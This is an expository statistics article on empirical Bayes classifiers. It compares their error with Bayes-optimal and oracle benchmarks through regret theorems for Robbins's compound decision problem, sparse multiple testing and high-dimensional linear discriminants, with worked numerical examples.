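# Empirical Bayes Classifiers: When Estimating the Prior from Data Matches the Bayes-Optimal Error and When It Does Not

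## What an empirical Bayes classifier estimates and how it is judged

An empirical Bayes classifier sorts cases into classes using a prior estimated partly from the data. A prior is a probability distribution over unknown quantities. In a standard Bayesian method, the analyst fixes the prior before seeing any data. In the empirical Bayes version, the analyst leaves it partly open, estimates it from the training data, and then predicts as if the estimate were true. The approach dates from the 1950s. The statistician Herbert Robbins named it in 1956, and it also grew out of Charles Stein's work on estimating many normal means at once, as the textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* recounts. Errors in the estimated prior can carry over into the predictions. How much they matter depends on what the prior governs and on which kind of error one counts.

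### Prior, likelihood and marginal likelihood

In binary classification, each case has a list of p features x, such as the expression levels of p genes, and a label y that is either +1 or −1. The training data D consist of n cases with known labels, and the task is to label a new x. Many classifiers compute a score θ·x, the sum of the features weighted by the vector θ, and convert it to a probability that y = +1 with the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 gives a probability of 1/2, and a score of 2 gives 0.88.

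The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability of the observed labels if the weights were θ. A common prior treats each weight as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, so that a large λ pulls the weights towards zero. The number λ is a hyperparameter: it fixes the prior. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution of the weights after the data have come in:

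p(θ | D, λ) = p(D | θ) p(θ | λ) / p(D | λ)

The denominator is the marginal likelihood, or evidence:

p(D | λ) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ | λ) dθ

The marginal likelihood is the average of the likelihood over all the weight vectors that the prior allows. For a fixed λ, it only makes the posterior sum to one, but when λ varies, it can be used to score priors. A very tight prior excludes the weights that fit the data, while a very loose one spreads most of its probability over weights that fit badly, so the marginal likelihood usually peaks somewhere between. Choosing the hyperparameter at that peak has several names, including evidence maximisation and type-II maximum likelihood, the term used in Williams's slides, *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*. The method is not limited to choosing one number. *Empirical Bayes for compound adaptive experiments* (2026) sets it out for an arbitrary family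 of candidate priors, where each choice of family gives a different procedure.

### Four classifiers

A point-estimate classifier commits to one weight vector. Ridge-penalised logistic regression is the standard case. It finds the θ̂ that minimises Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ θ·xᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖², and then predicts with

f_point(x) = σ(θ̂·x)

The estimate θ̂ is also the peak of the posterior under the normal prior above, so λ is both the penalty and the prior precision. Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation, which checks predictions on held-out data.

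An empirical Bayes classifier averages over the whole posterior, with the hyperparameter set to the value λ̂ that maximises the marginal likelihood:

f_EB(x) = ∫ σ(θ·x) p(θ | D, λ̂) dθ

A fully Bayesian classifier puts a prior on λ as well and averages over both:

f_FB(x) = ∫∫ σ(θ·x) p(θ | D, λ) p(λ | D) dθ dλ

Here p(λ | D) is proportional to p(D | λ) p(λ), so each λ is weighted by its marginal likelihood times its prior. If the marginal likelihood has one sharp peak, nearly all the weight falls close to λ̂ and the last two classifiers are almost the same. They can differ when the peak is broad. The same idea extends to a prior of unknown shape, where the analyst places a distribution on the prior itself. *Merging of Bayes and quasi-Bayes empirical Bayes procedures for Poisson compound decisions* (2026) traces this construction, called "Bayes empirical Bayes", to Deely and Lindley in 1981.

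The Bayes-optimal classifier uses the true prior and the true likelihood, marked here with a star, but it learns the weights from the same n cases as everyone else:

f_BO(x) = ∫ p*(y = 1 | x, θ) p*(θ | D) dθ

Nobody can run the Bayes-optimal classifier on real data, because the starred quantities are unknown. It is a benchmark for models in which the researcher specifies the data-generating process. An empirical Bayes classifier can fall short of it because the estimate λ̂ is off, or because the true process lies outside the assumed family, in which case no value of λ is right.

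Averaging over weights has an effect separate from the choice of λ. MacKay called it "moderation" in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*. Suppose the posterior for the score of some input is normal with mean 2 and variance 4. Plugging the mean into σ gives a probability of 0.88. Averaging σ over the distribution gives about 0.77, but the predicted label stays the same. The average is lower because the logistic curve flattens out at high scores, so scores below the mean lower the average more than scores above it raise it.

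This averaging is also the most computationally demanding part. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, note that it requires sampling from a high-dimensional distribution, so many practitioners replace the posterior with the Laplace approximation, a normal distribution centred on θ̂. They also point out that adding a second hyperparameter β to sharpen the likelihood would still leave only one number to estimate, because the marginal likelihood in their model depends only on the ratio λ/β.

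### Two problems under one name

Researchers use "empirical Bayes" for two different classification problems. In Robbins's problem, the analyst decides n labels together, and the unknown prior is, in the simplest case, the proportion π of positives among them. In the second, the analyst fits a single classifier with p weights or p feature means, and the prior is the distribution those p numbers came from.

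Estimating π and estimating a prior on the weights involve overlapping mathematics, since both infer a distribution from many parallel unknowns. When an analyst estimates π, every additional case is another draw from the prior. When the prior concerns weights, additional training cases sharpen the estimate of each weight, but the p weights remain the only draws from the prior, and the analyst never observes them directly. A wrong π shifts the cut-off between the classes, while a wrong prior on the weights can change how much each feature counts or change only the classifier's confidence.

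### Bayes-optimal error and oracle error

Two benchmarks are easy to confuse. The Bayes-optimal error is the error rate of f_BO, which knows the prior but has only n training cases. The oracle error is the rate that remains when the true parameters themselves are known, so that only the noise in the labels is left. The error of an empirical Bayes classifier then splits into

oracle error + (Bayes-optimal error − oracle error) + regret

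where regret means the excess over the rule that knows the true prior. Regret is the only part that a better estimate of the prior can remove.

Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, study the middle term. It cannot be negative, because someone who knows the true parameters can simulate a training set from them, apply any data-based rule to it, and so do at least as well as the best such rule. The term also cannot grow with n, because a rule can ignore an extra case. Xu and Raginsky bound it by quantities of order d/n or √(d/n), depending on the loss function, where d is the number of parameters. With few parameters and plenty of data, the two benchmarks are therefore nearly equal. In the proportional regime, where d grows in proportion to n, the bounds do not go to zero and the gap generally persists.

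*Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a solvable example in which the inputs are normally distributed and the label is the sign of a linear score plus normal noise. The score has variance 1 and the noise has standard deviation τ, so the oracle error is arctan(τ)/π, which is 0.148 for τ = 0.5. With ten training cases per dimension, the Bayes-optimal error is 0.173, and logistic regression with a vanishing penalty reaches 0.174. The shortage of data therefore adds 2.5 percentage points to the oracle error, and using logistic regression instead of the Bayes-optimal classifier adds about another 0.1 points. Despite its near-optimal error, logistic regression is overconfident in this example.

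The Bayes-optimal classifier is best on average over parameters drawn from the true prior, but another rule may beat it for a particular set of weights. Terminology for these benchmarks also varies. In Efron's (2019) *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes*, the "oracle" reveals the sorted list of true parameter values but not which observation belongs to which value. This amounts to knowing the prior, so it corresponds to the Bayes-optimal benchmark here. Efron's example has 1,500 unknown means in two clumps, each observed once with unit noise. The average squared error is 1 for the raw observations, 0.563 for the rule that uses the oracle's information, and 0.571 for a rule that estimates the prior. The regret from estimating the prior is 0.008, and it rises to about 0.08 with only 150 means.

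Theorists usually want a guarantee that holds whatever the prior is. Polyanskiy and Wu (2021), in *Sharp regret bounds for empirical Bayes and compound decision problems*, therefore define regret as the lowest worst-case excess loss that any procedure can achieve over a given class of priors.

### Why a poor probability can still give the right label

A classifier that estimates probabilities badly may still classify well. Write η(x) for the correct probability that y = +1 and η̂(x) for the estimate, with the rule that predicts +1 whenever η̂(x) is at least 1/2. Where η and η̂ fall on the same side of 1/2, the rule makes the same decision as the ideal one and there is no excess error. Where they fall on opposite sides, the ideal rule errs with probability min(η, 1 − η) and the estimated rule with probability max(η, 1 − η). The difference is |2η − 1|, which equals 2|η − 1/2|. But if 1/2 lies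 between η and η̂, then the distance from η to 1/2 is no greater than the distance from η to η̂. Averaging over inputs gives

excess error ≤ 2 E|η̂(x) − η(x)|

The excess error is at most twice the average absolute error of the estimated probability. This bounds the regret when η is f_BO, and the excess over the oracle error when η is the probability under the true parameters.

The bound can be nearly exact. If η = 0.6 and η̂ is just under 0.5, the excess is 0.2 and the bound is only slightly larger. It is often very loose, however. If η = 0.9 and η̂ = 0.6 at every input, the bound is 0.6 and the excess is zero. *On the rate of convergence of image classifiers* (2020) describes the mean-square version of the inequality as not tight and draws the usual conclusion that classifying is easier than estimating the probability. Good probability estimates guarantee good labels, but a classifier can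 also label well with poor estimates.

Dividing a linear score by a positive number T changes the probability the classifier reports, σ(θ·x/T), but not the label, because the sign of the score stays the same. For example, a score of 1 gives a probability of 0.73 when T = 1 and 0.98 when T = 1/4. Temperature scaling uses this property to correct a classifier's confidence after training by adjusting T on held-out data. A hyperparameter that only stretches or shrinks the whole weight vector therefore has no effect on the error rate when the threshold is zero. Ridge penalties generally do more than that, because changing λ also changes the weight vector's direction.

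### Measuring calibration

Since error rates are blind to this kind of mistake, stated probabilities need a measure of their own. Calibration compares them with actual frequencies. The calibration of a classifier f at level ℓ is

Δ_ℓ = ℓ − E[f*(x) | f(x) = ℓ]

where f*(x) is the true probability of the positive class. One collects all the inputs to which the classifier assigns probability ℓ and subtracts the true frequency of positives among them. If the classifier assigns 0.75 and only 65% are positive, Δ is 0.10. For levels above 1/2 a positive Δ means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. The expected calibration error, ECE, condenses this into one number by averaging |Δ_ℓ| over the levels that the classifier actually assigns:

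ECE = E|Δ_f(x)|

Clarté and colleagues prove that the Bayes-optimal classifier has Δ_ℓ = 0 at every level ℓ in their linear model. The result holds more generally because f_BO(x) is the probability of a positive label given the input and the training data, so among all cases with the same f_BO, the fraction with a positive label equals that value.

A well-calibrated classifier can still make useless predictions. When two classes are equally common, a classifier that assigns probability 1/2 to every input has an ECE of zero and an error rate of 50%. Calibration is measured by averaging over inputs with the same stated probability, and individual inputs in that group may have true probabilities far above or below it.

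### A worked example: shrinking feature means

A small example that can be solved by hand combines these ideas. Suppose positive cases have feature means μ = (μ₁, …, μ_p), negative cases have means −μ, and the classes are equally common. There are p = 10 features and n = 10 training cases, and each measurement has noise of variance 10. The analyst flips the sign of the negative cases and averages all 10 cases, which gives an estimate zⱼ of each μⱼ with noise of variance 1. Each μⱼ is drawn from a N(0, A) prior, with A unknown.

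If A were known, the best estimate of μⱼ would be Bzⱼ, where B = A/(1 + A) is the shrinkage factor. When A is unknown, it can be estimated from the marginal distribution of the data. Averaging over μⱼ gives zⱼ ~ N(0, A + 1), so the marginal likelihood depends on the data only through the sum of squares S = Σzⱼ². The likelihood is highest at Â = S/p − 1, or at zero if that is negative. For example, if p = 10 and S = 20, then Â = 1 and the estimated shrinkage factor Â/(1 + Â) is 0.5, which moves every zⱼ halfway to zero.

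Maximisation makes the estimated prior agree with the average of the posteriors it produces. Under Â = 1, each μⱼ has posterior mean zⱼ/2 and posterior variance 1/2, so the average posterior value of μⱼ² is (1/4)(20/10) + 1/2 = 1, which equals Â. *Empirical Bayes for compound adaptive experiments* derives a moment-matching property of this kind for the general method.

The classical rule for this problem, the James–Stein estimator, uses Â = S/(p − 2) − 1 and so shrinks the raw estimates by the factor 1 − (p − 2)/S, here 0.6. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives an exact formula for its average total squared error, which is pA/(1 + A) for the rule that knows A and 2/(1 + A) higher for the James–Stein rule. For p = 10 and A = 1, the error is 5 for the rule that knows A, 6 for James–Stein, and 10 for the raw estimates. The James–Stein error is therefore 20% higher than that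 of the rule that knows A. This relative penalty is 2/(pA), so with 100 features and A = 1 it drops to 2%. The penalty grows when A is small. At p = 10 and A = 0.1, the James–Stein rule has three times the error of the rule that knows A, but still only a little more than a quarter of the error of the raw estimates.

For classification, the 20% disappears. Averaging over the posterior of μ, the Bayes-optimal log-odds for a new input x come to

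2B (z·x) / (10 + B)

The quantity B multiplies the whole score, so every positive value of Â gives the same labels as the true A, and the regret in error rate is exactly zero. The exception is an estimate of exactly zero, which makes the score zero. Even with zero regret, the error rate is higher than that of an oracle that knows the feature means. For S = 20 and A = 1, the classifier's error rate is about 0.245, whereas the oracle's is 0.159 if the squares of the means sum to 10, their expected sum here.

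The stated probabilities do depend on Â. For an input with z·x = 20, the Bayes-optimal probability is 0.87, the James–Stein value of Â gives 0.91, and a classifier that plugs in the raw estimates z gives 0.98. All three depend on x only through z·x, so among the inputs to which the raw classifier assigns 0.98, the actual frequency of positives is 0.87 and Δ is 0.11. Shrinkage removes most of this overconfidence without changing any decisions.

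A fully Bayesian treatment would also allow for the uncertainty in A. For a further feature with observation z₀ and N others from which to estimate B by B̂, the chapter gives the posterior variance as

B̂ + (2/(N − 2)) [z₀(1 − B̂)]²

where plain substitution of B̂ would leave only the first term. The chapter obtains the same formula from a flat prior on A + 1. With N = 10, B̂ = 0.6 and z₀ = 3 the variance goes from 0.60 to 0.96, which widens the interval for that feature's mean by about a quarter. With N = 1,000 and the same B̂ the extra term is 0.003.

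An error in A changes the classifier's confidence but not its labels because the example is symmetric. Suppose instead that the noise in the estimated means has variance 1 for one feature and 4 for another. The shrinkage factors are then A/(A + 1) and A/(A + 4), and their ratio is 2.5 when A = 1 but 1.27 when A = 10. Using the wrong A therefore gives the noisier feature the wrong relative weight, which changes some labels.

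The assumed shape of the prior can do the same. Polyanskiy and Wu give an example of ten observations with unit noise, five scattered around 0 and five around 10. A single normal prior centred at zero has to be wide enough to cover both groups, so the James–Stein factor is 0.98, which is hardly any shrinkage. Computed from the five small values alone, the factor is 0.76. If these were feature means, a prior with two clumps would shrink the five weak features relative to the strong ones, which the normal prior cannot do for any value of A.

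## Regret theorems for deciding many labels at once

In 1951, Robbins posed the simplest version of the many-label problem, in which only π is unknown. There are n cases, each with one measurement xᵢ and a hidden label θᵢ, which is +1 or −1. The measurement is normal with mean θᵢ and variance 1. The analyst has to guess all n labels from the measurements alone.

### Robbins's rule

Suppose first that π is known. The log-ratio of the two normal densities, one centred at +1 and the other at −1, is ((x + 1)² − (x − 1)²)/2 = 2x. The log-odds that a case is positive are therefore 2x + log(π/(1 − π)), and the best rule assigns +1 whenever x exceeds

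c* = ½ log((1 − π)/π)

If the classes are equally common, the threshold is 0. It rises as positives become rarer, and for π = 0.1 it is about 1.10. A negative case exceeds this threshold with probability 0.018 and a positive case falls below it with probability 0.539, so the error rate is 0.9 × 0.018 + 0.1 × 0.539, or about 0.070.

An analyst who does not know π can use a threshold of 0. This rule has an error rate of 0.159 for every π, and it is minimax because no other rule has a lower worst-case error. At π = 0.1, however, it does worse than labelling every case −1 without looking at the data, which has an error rate of 0.100.

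Robbins noticed that the n measurements together contain information about π, although none of them comes with a label. Their average has expected value π − (1 − π) = 2π − 1, so

π̂ = (mean of x + 1)/2

is an unbiased estimate. The plug-in rule puts π̂ into the formula for the threshold. With 1,000 cases and π = 0.1, the rule that knows π makes about 70.1 mistakes on average, the plug-in rule about 70.5 and the minimax rule 158.7. The plug-in rule does lose slightly to the minimax rule at π = 0.5, where a threshold of 0 happens to be optimal, but the loss there is only about 0.24/n per case.

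### Why the regret is of order 1/n

The regret is much smaller than the typical error in π̂, which is of order 1/√n, because the regret is proportional to the square of the error in the threshold. Raising the threshold slightly changes the labels of the few cases just above it. At c*, those cases are equally likely to be positive or negative, so the mistakes avoided and the mistakes added cancel to first order.

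For a threshold c the error rate is

R(c) = (1 − π) P(Z > c + 1) + π P(Z < c − 1)

with Z standard normal. Its first derivative vanishes at c*, and its second derivative there is 2πφ(c* − 1), where φ is the standard normal density. At π = 0.1 this is 0.079. The variance of π̂ is 0.34/n, and a small error in π̂ shifts the threshold by 1/(2π(1 − π)) = 5.56 times as much, so the threshold has variance 10.5/n. Half of 0.079 times 10.5/n gives a regret of about 0.42/n for a fresh observation. The regret is the same, to leading order, for the n cases that supplied the estimate. Over all n labels the cost of not knowing π is thus about 0.42 of one mistake, however large n becomes.

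The expansion needs a reasonably large sample. With n = 100, π̂ is zero or negative in about 4% of samples, and the plug-in rule then labels every case −1.

The same reasoning works for other measurements and other ways of estimating π. Any fixed rule has some false-positive rate a and some miss rate b, and its error (1 − π)a + πb is a straight line in π. Let V(π) be the lowest error attainable at each π. As the lower edge of a family of straight lines, V is concave, and the rule that is optimal for π̂ corresponds to a line touching V at π̂. The regret is the height of that line above V at the true π. All the slopes b − a lie between −1 and 1, which gives

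regret ≤ 2 |π̂ − π|

An estimate with error of order n^(−1/2) therefore guarantees regret of at most that order for any model of the measurements. Where V is smooth near the true proportion, the gap between the line and the curve grows as the square of the estimation error, so the regret falls to order 1/n. In Robbins's problem at π = 0.1, the regret is approximately 1.23 (π̂ − π)².

The slower rate does occur when V has a corner. If the measurements carry no information about the labels, the best rule gives every case the more common label, and V(π) is the smaller of π and 1 − π, which has a corner at π = 1/2. When π = 0.45 and the analyst estimates it from 100 labelled cases, roughly one sample in six leads the analyst to choose the less common label. The error is then 0.55 instead of 0.45, so the regret averaged over all samples is about 0.016. If π approaches 1/2 at rate 1/√n as the sample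 grows, the chance of choosing the wrong label does not fall to zero, and the regret shrinks only like 1/√n.

### What labels add

Labelled training cases allow a direct estimate of π, the fraction of positives among them. Its variance is π(1 − π)/n, with no contribution from measurement noise. Without labels, maximum likelihood makes better use of the measurements than their average does. For Robbins's problem at π = 0.1 the large-sample figures are:

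| Estimate of π | n × variance of π̂ | n × regret |
|---|---|---|
| Average of unlabelled measurements | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Maximum likelihood, unlabelled | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Fraction of positives among labelled cases | 0.09 | 0.11 |

For estimating π, one labelled case is as informative as nearly four unlabelled ones under Robbins's simple estimate and about two and a half under maximum likelihood. Unlabelled cases are usually cheaper, though, and at n = 1,000 all three regrets are below 0.0005. This comparison assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample. If a study deliberately recruits equal numbers of patients and healthy controls, its fraction of positives gives no information about π, and the unlabelled population data are better for estimating it.

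The analysis here also makes the strong assumption that the two densities are known. If the analyst must estimate them, labels help estimate the densities as well as the proportion. *Favourable Missingness in Semi-Supervised Classification for Exponential Mixture Models* (2026) defines error rates for such fitted rules under fully and partly labelled data. Its model has the same degenerate case as Robbins's rule. Some fitted coefficients put every observation in one class, and the error rate then equals the proportion of the other class.

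### Fixed labels and the compound setting

So far each label has been a random draw with probability π. In Robbins's original problem, the labels θᵢ were fixed unknown constants, and the aim was to keep the total number of mistakes low for every possible sequence of them. Statisticians call this a compound decision problem.

Empirical Bayes methods still apply because the average error of a fixed threshold depends on the sequence only through its fraction of +1s. That fraction replaces π in the formula for R(c), and the natural benchmark is the best single threshold for the sequence. If exactly a tenth of the labels are positive, the plug-in rule makes about 0.53 more mistakes in total than this benchmark, compared with 0.42 when the labels are random.

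The compound figure is higher because the benchmark is stricter. When labels are random, the realised fraction of positives varies around π, and a rule that uses the realised fraction does slightly better than one that uses only π. Polyanskiy and Wu prove a general inequality of this kind for estimation under squared error: the worst-case total regret is at least as large in the compound setting as in the random one. Lower bounds for random parameters therefore also hold for fixed ones. Polyanskiy and Wu also consider a stronger benchmark, which may use all the measurements to decide each case as long as it treats the cases symmetrically, and regret against it is at least as large as regret against the first compound benchmark.

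### Priors of any shape

A single number describes the prior in Robbins's problem, but Polyanskiy and Wu ask how much regret grows when the prior can have any shape. They aim to estimate the θᵢ themselves with small squared error, so their bounds do not measure the number of wrong labels. For normal measurements, the total regret over n cases is at least of order (log n/log log n)² when the prior lies in a bounded interval, and at least of order log² n when the prior has normal-like tails. These bounds confirmed a 1979 conjecture by Singh that no procedure can keep the total regret bounded.

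For counts that follow a Poisson distribution, Polyanskiy and Wu obtain matching upper and lower bounds: (log n/log log n)² for bounded priors and log³ n for priors with exponential tails. An estimator that Robbins proposed in 1956 reaches both. For a case with count y it uses

(y + 1) × (number of cases with count y + 1)/(number of cases with count y)

If 100 cases have a count of 2 and 40 have a count of 3, the estimate for each case with a count of 2 is 3 × 40/100 = 1.2. This calculation doesn't require an explicit estimate of the prior.

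Some restriction on the prior's tails is necessary. If any prior on the real line is allowed, the worst-case total regret in the normal model is close to n, and estimating the prior gains nothing over using the raw measurements. For bounded priors in the same model, the best upper bound in 2021 was log⁵ n, well above the lower bound. *Minimax Optimality of the NPMLE for Gaussian Mixtures in Hellinger Distance* (2026) closes that gap with a constrained version of the NPMLE (the prior, of any shape, that makes the data most likely).

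*Function estimation in the empirical Bayes setting* (Kang, Polyanskiy and Teh, 2026) extends the theory to powers of the parameter θ. For θ^k and bounded priors, the optimal total regret is of order (log n/log log n)^(k+1) in both the normal and the Poisson model, which matches the earlier rate at k = 1. Estimating θ and then cubing the estimate does badly in the paper's Poisson simulation, because the posterior mean of θ³ differs from the cube of the posterior mean of θ.

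They also explain why posterior means can be accurate even when the prior is estimated poorly. In the normal model, the distance between the estimated and true priors shrinks extremely slowly, like 1/√(log n), yet posterior means computed from the estimate are almost as accurate as in a problem with one unknown parameter. Kang and colleagues show that the estimated prior differs from the true one mostly by placing small amounts of probability in slightly wrong places, and averaging over the posterior smooths out these errors.

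This helps only partly with deciding labels. When θ can only be ±1, the probability of a positive label is (E[θ | x] + 1)/2, so an accurate posterior mean gives an accurate probability. If the total squared-error regret is r, the excess classification error is then at most √(r/n) per case, by the inequality between probability error and label error in the previous section. Even when r is of constant order, this bound is only of order 1/√n, whereas the direct calculation gave 1/n. If θ can take any value and the label is its sign, the label is a step function of θ. The fast rates of Kang and colleagues depend on good polynomial approximation, and low-degree polynomials approximate a step poorly.

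### When positives are rare

The results for Robbins's problem assume that π stays fixed as n grows. In a gene expression study with 10,000 genes, perhaps ten differ between two groups of patients, so π = 0.001. The average of the measurements is useless for estimating a π this small, because in the ±1 model the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.005, five times π.

Small regret also tells us less about a procedure when positives are rare. Labelling every case negative has error π, so its regret is at most π and vanishes as positives become rarer. Theorists therefore ask whether the ratio of a procedure's error to that of the rule that knows the prior tends to 1. They also let the signals grow stronger as positives become rarer, because with signals of fixed size even that rule eventually misses almost all the positives.

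Bogdan, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010), in *Asymptotic Bayes-optimality under sparsity of some multiple testing procedures*, gave this criterion its standard form. In their model a negative case has a N(0, σ²) measurement and a positive case a N(0, σ² + τ²) measurement. With u = τ²/σ² and equal costs for both kinds of mistake, the rule that knows the prior labels a case positive when

x²/σ² ≥ (1 + 1/u) [log(1 + u) + 2 log((1 − π)/π)]

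For π = 0.001 and u = 30, the cut-off is at 4.2 noise standard deviations. The rule misses 55% of the positives and has an error rate of 0.00058, compared with 0.001 for labelling everything negative. About 4% of its errors are false positives.

Bogdan and colleagues compare this benchmark with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which statisticians normally use to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the cases labelled positive. The procedure converts each measurement to a p-value, the probability that a negative case would produce a measurement at least as extreme. It then sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/n, and labels the k cases with the smallest p-values positive. With n = 10,000 and α = 0.1, for example, it labels at least 20 cases positive if the 20th smallest p-value is at most 0.0002. Chance alone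 would produce about two p-values that small, a tenth of the 20.

This is an empirical Bayes method in a loose sense. It compares the number of extreme measurements actually observed with the number expected from negatives, so it learns the distribution of the data without estimating π or τ. Bogdan and colleagues prove that its error divided by the known-prior error tends to 1 whenever π is proportional to n^(−β), for any β above 0 and up to 1. The user does not need to know β. The theorem does require several other things:

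- The measurements are independent and σ is known.
- The signal strength u grows in proportion to log(1/π), so that the best rule finds some positives and misses others.
- With equal costs, the level α tends to zero, but more slowly than any power of 1/n.

A fixed level such as 0.05 does not meet the last condition, but it becomes optimal if the loss from a false positive gradually shrinks relative to the loss from a miss. The proof bounds the expected number of false positives by a constant times α times the number of true positives. This bound becomes negligible as α shrinks, and α shrinks slowly enough to leave the miss rate almost unchanged. *Asymptotic Bayes optimality under sparsity for generally distributed effect sizes* (2010) extends the theory to other distributions of signal strength, and *Asymptotic Bayes Optimality Under Sparsity of the Gavrilov-Benjamini-Sarkar Step-Down Testing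 Procedure* (2026) applies the same criterion to a related procedure.

### How slowly the ratio approaches 1

A ratio that tends to 1 may still be far from 1 at realistic sample sizes. In *On false discovery rate thresholding for classification under sparsity*, Neuvial and Roquain (2011) derive how fast the ratio approaches 1 for Benjamini–Hochberg with a suitably chosen α. They assume that the share of positives the best rule detects stays away from 0 and 1. The relative excess error is of order 1/√(log n) when positives have a shifted mean and 1/log n when they have a larger variance. Both rates hold for the n cases at hand and for a fresh observation. At n = 1,000,000, the two expressions equal 0.27 and 0.07 before multiplication by unknown constants, compared with 0.000001 for the corresponding factor in Robbins's problem.

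The difficulty is partly that α controls the average share of negatives among all cases beyond the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold, whereas the best rule's threshold is the point where a case is equally likely to be positive or negative. Most cases beyond a threshold are more extreme than a case at it. The α at which the two thresholds coincide depends on the unknown sparsity and signal strength. With a million cases, a thousand positives and a shift large enough for the best rule to find half of them, this α is about 0.17.

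The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does better in practice than the bounds suggest. In one shifted-mean example with n = 1,000, Neuvial and Roquain calculate an upper bound of about 1.01 on the relative excess, which is too large to be useful, while the actual excess is below 0.1. That example uses an idealised threshold computed from the true distribution of the data. They also compute the exact error of the real procedure for up to 10,000 cases, over a grid of sparsity levels and detection rates, and compare it with a Bayes rule that uses a guessed prior. The Bayes rule performs poorly when its guessed sparsity level is wrong, and increasingly so as n grows, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg stays close to the optimum over a wide range of sparsity levels. Fixed levels of 0.1 to 0.25 often do well too, even though in theory they are not optimal in the limit.

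### Estimating the proportion of signals directly

*On spike and slab empirical Bayes multiple testing* (Castillo and Roquain, 2018) studies a method that, unlike Benjamini–Hochberg, estimates π. The method uses a spike-and-slab prior, under which each of the n means θᵢ is exactly zero with probability 1 − w and otherwise comes from a heavy-tailed distribution. It picks the w between 1/n and 1 that maximises the marginal likelihood, which has a single peak. It then computes the posterior probability that each mean is zero and gives a positive label to the cases where this probability is below a cut-off t, such as 1/2.

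The true means are fixed in this analysis, so the prior is only a device for building the rule. Castillo and Roquain assume that at most s of the n means are nonzero, with s no larger than n raised to some power below 1. They prove that the method's false discovery rate tends to zero for every such set of means, including those with weak signals. If every nonzero mean exceeds √(2 log(n/s)) by a constant factor above 1, the share of missed signals also tends to zero. Just below that boundary, no rule that thresholds the measurements can keep the sum of these two rates under 1 in the worst case. The method therefore succeeds wherever a rule of this type can. This result is weaker than matching the known-prior error, because two procedures can both have error rates tending to zero while one makes many times more mistakes than the other.

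*Sharp multiple testing boundary for sparse sequences* (Abraham, Castillo and Roquain, 2021) gives the lowest possible worst-case number of wrong labels when n cases include s signals of size at least √(2 log(n/s)) + b, for any fixed number b. In the limit, this number is s times P(Z > b), where Z is a standard normal variable. The spike-and-slab method reaches this value without knowing s or b. With a million cases and 100 signals, the boundary √(2 log(n/s)) is 4.3 noise standard deviations. The limiting formula gives 50 wrong labels if the signals lie exactly at the boundary and 16 if they are one standard deviation stronger. Convergence is slow, however, and in simulations with a million cases and 20 signals the error rates had not yet reached their limits.

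Very strong signals are harder to adapt to than moderate ones. Abraham and colleagues show that when signals are so large that the best rule's expected number of mistakes tends to zero, no procedure can match its rate of improvement at every unknown sparsity and signal strength. The gap is a factor that grows as a power of n, the number of cases. For a million cases with a thousand signals, their formula implies that this region starts at signals of about nine noise standard deviations. The best rule makes so few mistakes here that a single wrong label can greatly increase the ratio of a procedure's error to the best rule's, so the failure matters much less in practice than in the theorem. An analyst who knows either the number of signals or their minimum size can avoid it.

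The other difficult case is when the number of positives stays bounded as n grows, for instance at ten. The theorem of Abraham and colleagues does not cover this case, because it requires s to tend to infinity. Bogdan and colleagues prove that Benjamini–Hochberg remains optimal when π is proportional to 1/n, but doubt that a method that estimates the prior can be. With so few positives, their distribution cannot be estimated consistently, however large n is. Bogdan and colleagues also cite earlier simulations at very small π in which Bayesian methods did worse than both Benjamini–Hochberg and the Bonferroni correction, which estimates nothing and labels a candidate positive only if its p-value is below 0.05/n.

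## Error bounds for classifiers with many features and few samples

Classifying tumours is the reverse of Robbins's problem because the analyst uses thousands of gene measurements to predict a single label, and may have data from only a few dozen patients to learn what each gene contributes.

The standard model has two classes, +1 and −1, and p features that are independent and normal with variance 1 within each class. Let α be the mean vector of class +1 minus that of class −1, and let m be the midpoint between the two. If the means are known and the classes are equally common, the best rule is Fisher's linear discriminant, which predicts +1 when α·(x − m) is positive. Its error rate, called the oracle error, is Φ(−‖α‖/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A class separation ‖α‖ of 6 gives an oracle error of 0.0013.

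### How small errors add up

In practice the analyst has to replace the means with class averages. With n/2 training cases per class, each estimated difference α̂ⱼ has noise of variance 4/n. This is small for one feature, but over all the features the squared noise adds up to about 4p/n, and the error rate becomes approximately

Φ(−‖α‖² / (2√(‖α‖² + 4p/n)))

*High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008) proves a limit theorem of this form. With n = 50, p = 10,000 and a separation of 6, the squared noise totals 800, against a squared separation of 36, and the error rate is 0.27 instead of the Bayes-optimal 0.0013. The estimated vector α̂ is about 78 degrees from α.

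The formula tends to 1/2 whenever ‖α‖² is small compared with √(p/n). ‖α‖² can still grow without limit under that condition, so the oracle error can go to zero while the error of the rule based on raw averages tends to 1/2. When noise dominates α̂, its direction is close to random, and Fan and Fan also show that a classifier that projects the data onto a random direction does no better than chance in the limit if ‖α‖²/p tends to zero.

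Unequal class sizes make things worse. Suppose the 50 cases split into 30 and 20. The smaller class's average is noisier, so new cases from either class tend to lie further from it. The rule mislabels 99% of new cases from the smaller class and almost none from the larger one, according to the version of the formula for unequal classes.

One remedy is to use fewer features. Fan and Fan rank the features by their t-statistics and keep the number that minimises an estimate of the error. If ten features already account for the whole separation of 6, their formula implies that adding another lowers the error only if its true difference exceeds 0.28, about the standard error of its estimate. In a simulation with 4,500 features, of which about 90 differed between the classes, the error rate was 0.25 with all the features and 0.013 with the best number of them.

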